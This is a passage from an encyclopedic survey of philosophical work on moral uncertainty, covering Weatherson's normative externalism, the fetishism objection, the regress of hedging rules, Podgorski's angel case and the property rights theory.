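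Weatherson's paper contains a partial answer. Annie receives weak evidence that her brother Jack has done something horrible. Her credence that he is guilty rises slightly, but she reasonably values their relationship as much as before. So a person's credences about what is valuable can change without a change in what she values. The example shows that Martha can have doubts about meat without starting to care about cows. It doesn't show that she couldn't start to care, or that it would be a fault if she did. Weatherson needs one of those stronger claims to show that every hedger is guilty of fetishism, so Sepielli's position seems stronger here.

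Tarsney uses an idea from the philosopher James Dreier to describe another way doubt could lead to direct concern. A good person may want to become someone who cares, for their own sake, about the things that matter. If she thinks animal suffering might matter, she has a reason to develop some concern for animals, and she can then refuse the steak out of that concern. MacAskill and colleagues also reject the choice between caring about rightness and caring about what makes acts right. They think a person is deficient if she cares only about rightness, but also if she doesn't care at all whether her acts are wrong.

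Martha might also worry about thick moral properties. "Cowardly" is a thick term because it both describes an act and condemns it, whereas "wrong" is thin because it only condemns. Weatherson concedes that it isn't fetishistic to avoid an act because it would be cowardly, be free-riding, or break the Golden Rule, and that even the risk of such things can be a reason to avoid it. He had once tried to answer Guerrero's arguments for vegetarianism in the same way as the "Might" Argument, but he came to think that they might rely only on risks of this kind. Still, he expects such reasons to be weak in many cases. For example, letting somebody else kill the animals you eat might be cowardly, but it probably isn't, and it wouldn't be a terrible form of cowardice if it were.

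Sepielli replies that many thick properties are much more serious than this. Martha could worry that killing a cow is tantamount to murder, or Agnes that an abortion would severely wrong the foetus, and neither worry is easy to outweigh. He says he found worries of this sort in himself when he first came to hold his view.

Weatherson could object that murder is wrongful killing, so fearing that an act is murder is just fearing that it is wrong. But calling an act cowardly also implies a reason against it, and he accepts that people can reasonably want to avoid cowardice. Tarsney adds that if every moral doubt can be restated in thick terms, Weatherson has in effect given up his position. Many ordinary worries about meat and abortion can be restated this way, but perhaps not every doubt can. The Kantians' quarrel on the dean's committee, for example, is hard to restate.

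### Caring about rightness when in doubt

Even if hedgers do have to aim at rightness itself, Sepielli doesn't think this would make their motives bad. Smith criticised people who ultimately care only about rightness, but someone could act directly out of concern for other people when she is confident about what matters, and aim at rightness only when she is in doubt. Sepielli also asks what better motive is open to someone who is already unsure. If she doesn't hedge, she has to take what he calls a leap of faith, which looks reckless by her own standards.

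Weatherson considers the milder suggestion that rightness could be one concern among several. He answers that other concerns could then outweigh it, so the "Might" Argument would fail. This is a fair reply to an argument that Martha must not eat the steak, but a defender of parity can accept that other concerns sometimes outweigh moral risks. To show that moral risks should carry no weight, Weatherson needs his stronger claim that rightness as such should play no part in people's motives.

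The stronger claim is hard to reconcile with acts of conscience. Tarsney mentions someone who returns an over-generous tax refund "because it was the right thing to do", and most people would admire her for it. Weatherson has to say that people like her act on some other value, such as fairness, even if they can't name it. He admits that this is "not optimal", because they wouldn't describe their motives that way.

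Hicks tries to show that hedging can be admirable even on a theory of moral worth that favors Weatherson's position. On this theory, an act deserves moral credit only if the person does it in response to the reasons that justify it. She argues that obstacles to doing right can create new moral reasons. If a corrupt politician is blocking a just law, voters have a reason to remove him, or to find a way around him if they can't. Moral uncertainty is also an obstacle, so people have a reason to resolve it or, if they can't, sometimes a reason to choose a safe option. A hedger who responds to this reason can deserve credit. Weatherson would presumably deny that moral uncertainty creates such reasons, and Hicks says she hasn't fully defended the claim that it does.

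Hicks's comparison of two people who both "just want to do the right thing" is more persuasive. Anthony is wondering whether to set his cat on fire for fun. He knows exactly what this would involve, but isn't sure whether it would be right. Fatima is deciding whether to fail a student for plagiarism, which she thinks would be fair but perhaps not in the student's interest. Only Anthony's attitude is horrifying. Hicks explains that his idea of rightness is empty, since apparently anything could count as right. Fatima already knows some clear cases of right and wrong, and these limit what she could come to think right. Martha is presumably more like Fatima. People like Martha may even want to act permissibly because they care about animals and don't know what they owe them.

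### From a bad motive to a false norm

Sepielli next grants that hedgers have a bad motive but denies that this makes hedging a mistake. A bad motive may reduce the credit a person deserves, but it doesn't usually change what she ought to do. Someone who would rescue a drowning child only to get on television still ought to rescue the child. Weatherson makes a similar distinction about the dean. If plan B were the catastrophe, he says, there would be something good about Frank's choosing plan A, even for the wrong reasons.

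Weatherson never says outright that a norm must be false if people can follow it only from a bad motive. But as Sepielli points out, Weatherson's analogy needs some such link between motives and norms. Without it, Martha and Bob could have similar motives for playing safe, and it still wouldn't follow that both are free to ignore the risk.

The bad motive could be evidence that the norm is false, but then something else must make it false. Sepielli also imagines a case in which everyone necessarily acts from fetishistic motives, whatever principles they follow. That would be regrettable, but it would be odd to conclude that no principles about how to act are true.

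This reply seems the most damaging, because it works even if Weatherson is right about hedgers' motives. It doesn't affect his point about Bob, that a reason to protect what matters is not automatically a reason to protect whatever might matter. But that point removes only one argument for hedging, and Sepielli's main argument is a different one, that people in moral doubt need norms that can guide them.

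### Doubt as a reason to think

Sepielli finally appeals to the intuition he thinks most strongly supports his side, that uncertainty about which moral view is correct can itself be a reason to think further. Weatherson agrees that moral reflection is good practice, but he says that people who reflect are trying to put their values in order and reconcile them when they conflict, rather than looking for goodness as such.

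Sepielli replies that this explains only why reflection is sometimes right, not why uncertainty makes it right. He gives the example of the disputed health effects of DHA, a fatty acid. In one sense only the researchers who are wrong about it need to do more work, but in another sense they all do, because nobody has established the answer. He thinks the same is true of hard moral questions, such as whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. But if moral uncertainty never affects what people ought to do, it can't give them a reason to think, since thinking is also something they do.

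Weatherson's account handles people whose values conflict fairly well. Someone torn between fairness and kindness has a reason to reconcile them, even if the view she currently leans towards is correct. Martha is harder for him to explain because she doesn't value the cow's interests, so she has no such conflict, and her opinion about meat is already true. It isn't clear why, on his account, she should have read the philosophical literature before deciding that she could eat steak.

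### A difficulty about moral facts

Weatherson ends his paper with an objection he cannot fully answer. He needs moral claims to differ enough from ordinary factual claims that doubt about them plays a different part in decisions. This suggests some form of anti-realism, on which moral claims don't describe facts the way claims about drugs or bottles do. But he also thinks the moral facts matter more than anyone's beliefs about them, however reasonable, which suggests realism.

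Weatherson sees no contradiction here if talk of moral facts doesn't commit him to much. Some expressivists, for example, hold that moral claims express attitudes but still speak of moral facts. He would also like his view to be compatible with a thoroughgoing realism, so that it doesn't depend on disputes about the nature of morality. For a realist, how much a cow's life matters is a fact that Martha could be wrong about. Weatherson then has to explain why her uncertainty about that fact shouldn't affect her decision, when Carla's uncertainty about what is in the bottle should affect hers. He suggests that the metaphysical status of a truth, such as whether it is necessary or contingent, may have very little to do with its proper role in deliberation. He says he doesn't know how to defend this suggestion and show that it would solve the problem.

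## Whether moral uncertainty can be left out of advice about action

Anyone who thinks that Martha's doubt should affect her choice needs a rule for how it should do so. The simplest candidate is ProbWrong, which forbids any option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. But Weatherson argues that nobody who is certain of this rule can consistently stay unsure whether eating meat is wrong. The size of the doubt makes no difference. Someone 99.9 per cent sure that eating meat is permissible would have to conclude that it is wrong, just as someone 50 per cent sure would. Believers in ProbWrong could avoid the contradiction only by being completely certain about every moral question on which they have an option they know is permissible.

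Sepielli, in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, agrees that nothing can fill the gap in the "Might" Argument, but he doesn't think this harms the parity view. A hedging rule has to consider how wrong an act might be and how strong the reasons for it are, as well as whether it is "wrong" or "permissible". Suppose a steak is worth 1 unit of good to Martha, and she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that eating it is wrong. If the wrong would be worth −10, her doubt counts for −0.1 and she may eat, but if it would be worth −1000, her doubt counts for −10 and she should not. ProbWrong treats these two situations alike.

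Sepielli also treats the "should" in hedging rules as a separate, subjective one that depends on how likely the various moral views are to be correct. Martha can therefore be sure that she subjectively should refuse the steak and still be unsure whether eating it is objectively wrong. This avoids the contradiction, but only if there is a second sense of "should" that takes account of moral doubt. Sepielli believes there is one mainly because people in moral doubt need guidance.

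### Zania and the demand for guidance

Russell presses the point with a case from Weatherson's book. Pranksters have told Zania that unless she plays a prank on Vicky, they will prank Vicky and 100 other people. Pranking Vicky would have the best consequences, but it might treat her as a mere means. Weatherson answers that Zania should prank Vicky if consequentialism is true and should not if the deontological theory is true, and that "that's all there is to say about this case."

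This doesn't help Zania, because she doesn't know which theory is true. Russell compares her to Mookie in Spike Lee's film *Do the Right Thing*. A respected old man tells Mookie always to do the right thing. Mookie later has to decide whether to turn a mob's anger away from a pizzeria's owner and his son and onto the building. He throws a trash can through the window, and the crowd wrecks the pizzeria but leaves the two men unharmed. Russell thinks Mookie probably chose correctly, but the old man's advice was no use to him.

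Weatherson maintains that his view does offer guidance. An externalist adviser who has made up her mind about consequentialism can give Zania definite advice. The difficulty arises when the adviser is as unsure as Zania, or when Zania has nobody to ask.

Weatherson's book also raises a dilemma for internalists. If they advise people to follow the principles they actually accept, they must approve of Robespierre, who sincerely followed his own principles during the Terror. They could instead advise people to follow the principles that their evidence supports, but people can be wrong about what those are. Antoine, another of Weatherson's characters, believes his evidence supports killing pranksters. If he should follow what it really supports, he is again subject to a standard that he doesn't recognise.

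Russell thinks this leaves out a third possibility, that people should make an honest effort to do the best they can. That is a plausible test of whether someone has an excuse, as the earlier discussion of blame showed, but it is less useful as advice. Zania may have thought as hard as anyone could and still be evenly divided about whether to prank Vicky, and "do your best" won't settle the question. Russell himself wonders whether it fails to offer guidance.

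### Weatherson's regress

Maximizing expected moral value does seem to offer more, since Zania could apply it to the credences she already has. Weatherson replies that people can be unsure about such rules too. He imagines an agent with four options. Option A is right, but she thinks it is horrible and rules it out. She divides her credence among three moral theories, on which the other options have the values below. An option is permissible on a theory if its value on that theory is zero or more.

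| Option | Theory X (credence 0.5) | Theory Y (credence 0.1) | Theory Z (credence 0.4) | Probability that it is permissible | Expected moral value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

(Weatherson gives the expected value of D as −2, but his figures yield 0.5 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) = −1. The ranking is the same.)

The agent reads Ted Lockhart, who recommends B, the option most likely to be permissible. Then she reads Sepielli, who recommends D, the option with the highest expected moral value. She can't decide between them, so she resolves never to choose an option that any plausible rule ranks last. Lockhart's rule ranks D last and Sepielli's ranks B last, so she chooses C, which neither of them recommends. She could have doubts about this compromise too, and then she would need another rule.

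Weatherson concludes that every theorist has to be a little bit externalist, in that they must at some point judge people by a standard those people may sincerely reject. Weatherson would rather this standard be about what is valuable than about a technical method for handling doubt.

Defenders of parity can't answer by adding rules, because the agent could doubt each new one. They could say that maximizing expected moral value is correct whether or not she accepts it, so she should choose D. Weatherson would ask why the rule that applies regardless of what she accepts shouldn't be "do what is right".

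Stopping at expected moral value isn't arbitrary. It depends on credences, which people can usually at least estimate, whereas "do what is right" depends on what they don't know. Far more people have doubts about meat or abortion than about whether to follow Lockhart or Sepielli on moral uncertainty. So a rule that accounts for the first kind of doubt but not the second can help many people, even if it can't help everyone. The same rule doesn't have to help everyone, provided that each person has some rule she can use.

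This answer makes guidance a matter of degree and weakens the original argument. If a rule can apply to people who can't use it, Zania's inability to use the true moral theory doesn't show that she needs a different "ought". Sepielli acknowledges that the demand for guidance threatens a regress and has sketched a solution in other papers. He also argues that people can't escape such rules by acting without one, because someone who knowingly takes a leap of faith has implicitly accepted a rule about what to do when in doubt.

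The regress rules out the claim that only the parity view can guide people, since some people will be unable to use its rules too. It doesn't show that the parity view is false. Jackson's doctor might also have doubts about decision theory and suspect that she should prescribe whichever drug is most likely to be the best. Weatherson would still say that she should prescribe the safe drug, because it is wrong to endanger a patient over a skin complaint, whatever she thinks about decision theory. A defender of parity can likewise say that people should take moral risk into account, whatever they think about decision theory.

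A person could even be unsure whether Weatherson or his opponents are right. In *Who's Afraid of Normative Externalism?* (2022), Zoë Johnson King asks what someone should do if she doesn't know which moral theory is true or whether that uncertainty is morally relevant.

### Mistakes about one's own principles

In the fourth chapter of *Normative Externalism*, Weatherson gives another argument against parity. If factual and moral ignorance deserve similar treatment because both are ignorance, then every kind of ignorance should count, including ignorance of one's own principles.

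Suppose, to invent an example, that parents ought to divide their estates equally. A father's own principle is that the eldest child should get the most, and he judges other families by it. But he mistakenly thinks he has always believed in rewarding the most successful child. He leaves everything to his youngest daughter, who is the richest. He has violated both the true principle and his own, although his act fits the principle he thinks he has.

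Someone who treats every kind of ignorance alike would have to find something good to say about the father. Weatherson considers several suggestions and finds none plausible, so at least one kind of ignorance doesn't count. A defender of parity who argues that moral ignorance should count because factual ignorance does must therefore explain what those two have in common that the father's ignorance lacks.

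This makes it harder for MacAskill and colleagues to argue that it would be odd if moral propositions were the only exception, since there now seems to be another. They can reply that their rule has to start from something, and that it starts from the credences people have, not the credences they think they have. That seems reasonable, but it implies that some factual ignorance doesn't count either, because what a person believes is an ordinary fact about him, and the father is ignorant of such a fact.

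### An angel's present

All these arguments assume that moral doubts can be separated from factual ones, and usually they can. As Podgorski notes, becoming convinced of utilitarianism wouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether a policy would raise GDP. But he also describes a wise friend, Ulrikke, who spends her Saturdays volunteering for the cause she judges worthiest. If relieving poverty is the worthiest cause, she is probably at the homeless shelter. Someone who doesn't know which cause is worthiest therefore can't be sure where she is.

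Podgorski uses this kind of connection to build a counterexample to the asymmetry view. An angel brings Heloise a birthday present and tells her something very good will happen if she opens it. She knows the angel is honest and never wrong about what is good. From the squeal inside, she can tell the box contains one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. On Theory A, releasing an azzip has a value of +1 and releasing a buzzip has a value of −2. On Theory B, the two values are swapped. Heloise gives each theory a credence of 0.5, and Theory A is true.

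She should open the box. If Theory A is true it must contain an azzip, and if Theory B is true it must contain a buzzip, so the result is good either way. But the asymmetry view takes into account only her doubts about the contents, not her doubts about the theories. The calculation therefore uses the true theory's values and her 0.5 credence in each creature: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. Leaving the box shut is worth 0, so on that view she shouldn't open it.

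If a devil had brought the box and promised something very bad, her credences about its contents would be the same. Any rule based only on those credences must therefore treat the two presents alike, however it handles risk, and it will be wrong about at least one of them.

The usual formula for expected moral value also fails, since it gives opening the angel's box a value of −0.5 on each theory. But its defenders can easily repair it by using, for each theory, the credences about the contents that Heloise would have if she supposed that theory to be true. The angel's box is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the devil's 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−2) = −2. Podgorski argues that those who ignore moral doubt altogether can't make this repair.

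They could borrow Weatherson's complaint about motives and say that Heloise should care about what the creature will do, not about goodness as such. Podgorski thinks this is probably their best reply, but the complaint would have to apply to Heloise even though she knows that opening the box is good and so isn't hedging. It would also have to apply if the angel had promised something fair or kind, and Weatherson accepts that people may act for reasons of that sort.

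Another reply is to use the credences Heloise would have if she supposed the true theory to be true. That gives the right answer about both presents but a strange one in a case of Podgorski's, where hedonistic utilitarianism is stipulated to be true. Tom accepts it, but Huck is confident that property rights are inviolable. Tom wants them to steal a neighbour's book that they are both highly confident contains all the moral truths. He will be pleased if it agrees with him and will go on a rampage if it doesn't. Huck expects a rampage and could have no sensible motive for helping. Yet on this proposal he should help steal the book, because if utilitarianism is true, the book will please Tom.

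A third response is that nobody can rationally doubt the true moral theory, so Heloise should have been certain of Theory A all along. Podgorski finds this far too demanding, because moral theory is hard and rational people can have misleading intuitions.

### Robinson's defence

In *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, Robinson argues that cases like Heloise's don't refute the asymmetry view, though she doesn't claim that the view is true. Heloise knows what the angel has promised and that it is trustworthy, and these are facts about the angel. Given those facts, opening the angel's box is worth +1 and opening the devil's is worth −2, with no need to mention azzips, buzzips or moral theories.

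Robinson compares this to a case without moral doubt. A friend, who is nice 90 per cent of the time, offers you a pie from a bakery that sells delicious pies worth +1 and prank pies full of exploding ink worth −2. You know that the pie is either an azzi or a buzzi, and that one kind is the prank version of the other. But you don't know which kind this one is, or which of two naming rules the bakery uses to mark the pranks. You can ignore the names and calculate the pie's expected value as 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7.

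The comparison isn't exact, however. Putting the pie names and naming rules back into the calculation still gives 0.7, but putting the creatures back into Heloise's calculation and valuing them by the true theory returns the result to −0.5. Defenders of the asymmetry view therefore need a reason to leave the creatures out.

Later in her paper, Robinson considers Tia, who must decide whether to let doctors give her child an intelligence-boosting serum and is torn between two moral theories. Tia believes that a new superintelligent AI knows everything and would truthfully tell her which theory is correct. What the AI would say is a factual matter, but Tia is unsure of it only because she is unsure which theory is correct. Since the asymmetry view counts factual doubt but not moral doubt, it seems to imply both that Tia's doubt counts and that it doesn't.

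Robinson's solution is to classify doubts by their source. A doubt is moral if it is, or results from, doubt about a fundamental moral truth, even when it concerns a factual question. On this view, Tia's doubt about the AI and Heloise's doubt about what is in the box are both moral, so neither counts. But this seems to bring back the problem with Huck. In a version of his story where he is certain that the book is accurate, his doubt about what it says comes entirely from his moral doubt. If that doubt doesn't count, he should apparently help Tom steal the book.

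Cases like Ulrikke's need different treatment, because she is only likely to be right about which cause is worthiest. Robinson imagines having to deliver an urgent message to such a friend. Where you should go depends on where she probably is, which depends partly on your moral credences. Robinson suggests that the best procedure for deciding where to go would still refer only to the friend's whereabouts. Robinson admits that this is something of a concession, since moral doubt can then indirectly affect what people ought to do. The concession is small for Weatherson's side, because Harman already accepts moral opinions as evidence about facts.

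Robinson also replies to the case of Sophie, who doesn't know whether her doubt about chickens is moral or factual. MacAskill and colleagues thought it bizarre that she might pay a lot to find out. But many defenders of parity think that what people should do depends on their exact credences, so it could sometimes be worth paying to find out what those credences are too. And learning that her doubt was moral wouldn't tell Sophie what to do, because that would depend on a moral truth she doesn't know.

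### Different rules for moral doubt

Someone could reject parity and still think that moral doubt matters. The Happier Lives Institute published a paper in 2022 that defends a view of this kind, the property rights theory. Its main example is a donor who has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours global health charities and 0.4 in one that favours helping future generations. Suppose that on each theory a dollar does five times as much good in the favoured cause as in the other. If she gives *h* per cent of her money to health, the expected moral value is

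0.6 × (100 + 4*h*) + 0.4 × (500 − 4*h*) = 260 + 0.8*h*.

This is highest when *h* is 100, so she should give everything to health. Many people would find it more natural to split the money 60 to 40.

The property rights theory supports the split. It represents each moral theory as an imaginary person who is certain that the theory is true and owns a share of the donor's resources equal to the donor's credence in it. These people can spend their shares as they like, trade, and make contracts. According to the property rights theory, the donor should do whatever they would end up doing.

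Contracts allow for hedging. Suppose two theories have equal credence, and 100 units of money can be spent on goods X, Y and Z. On one theory, each unit spent on X is worth 10, on Y 9, and on Z −10. On the other, the values of X and Z are swapped. If each imaginary owner spends 50 units on her favourite good, the total is 500 − 500 = 0 on both theories. If they agree to buy only Y, the total is 900 on both. So they choose the safe option, as Jackson's doctor does. Weatherson says people in moral doubt should not hedge in this way.

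Splitting resources in this way would often be a mistake under factual uncertainty. Suppose someone can bet at even odds on either of two horses, and is 60 per cent sure that the first will win. She would expect to make less by dividing her stake 60 to 40 than by betting it all on that horse. The Happier Lives Institute paper therefore has to explain why moral uncertainty is different, and it offers three reasons.

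One is that different theories have no common scale of value. The paper applies this even to two versions of utilitarianism that differ only over whether animals count, which is very close to Susan's case. MacAskill and colleagues assume that saving a human matters equally on both versions. The paper replies that it might matter more on the version where only human welfare has value. If so, the calculation used to recommend that Susan split the drug has no basis, although she might still have other reasons to split it.

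Another reason is that factual risks can average out. A person who bets on many rolls of a die will almost certainly do best in the long run by maximizing expected value, because the rolls are independent. A moral theory that is true of one meal is true of the next, so a mistake about it would be repeated at every meal. But many factual mistakes would be repeated too. If a food additive is poisonous, it is poisonous at every meal, and people still weigh that risk in the ordinary way.

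The Happier Lives Institute paper's last reason is that parity itself can start a regress. If someone is certain of parity but unsure whether to handle factual risks by maximizing expected value or by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, parity requires her to be equally unsure how to handle moral risks. That is a further doubt about what she ought to do, so the same question arises about how to handle it, and so on. The paper suggests that if she gives up parity, she could be certain of the property rights theory, since her doubts about factual risk no longer have to extend to moral risk. But giving up parity gives her no reason to be certain of that theory, so Weatherson's agent, who is already torn between Lockhart and Sepielli, would just have one more rule to choose from.
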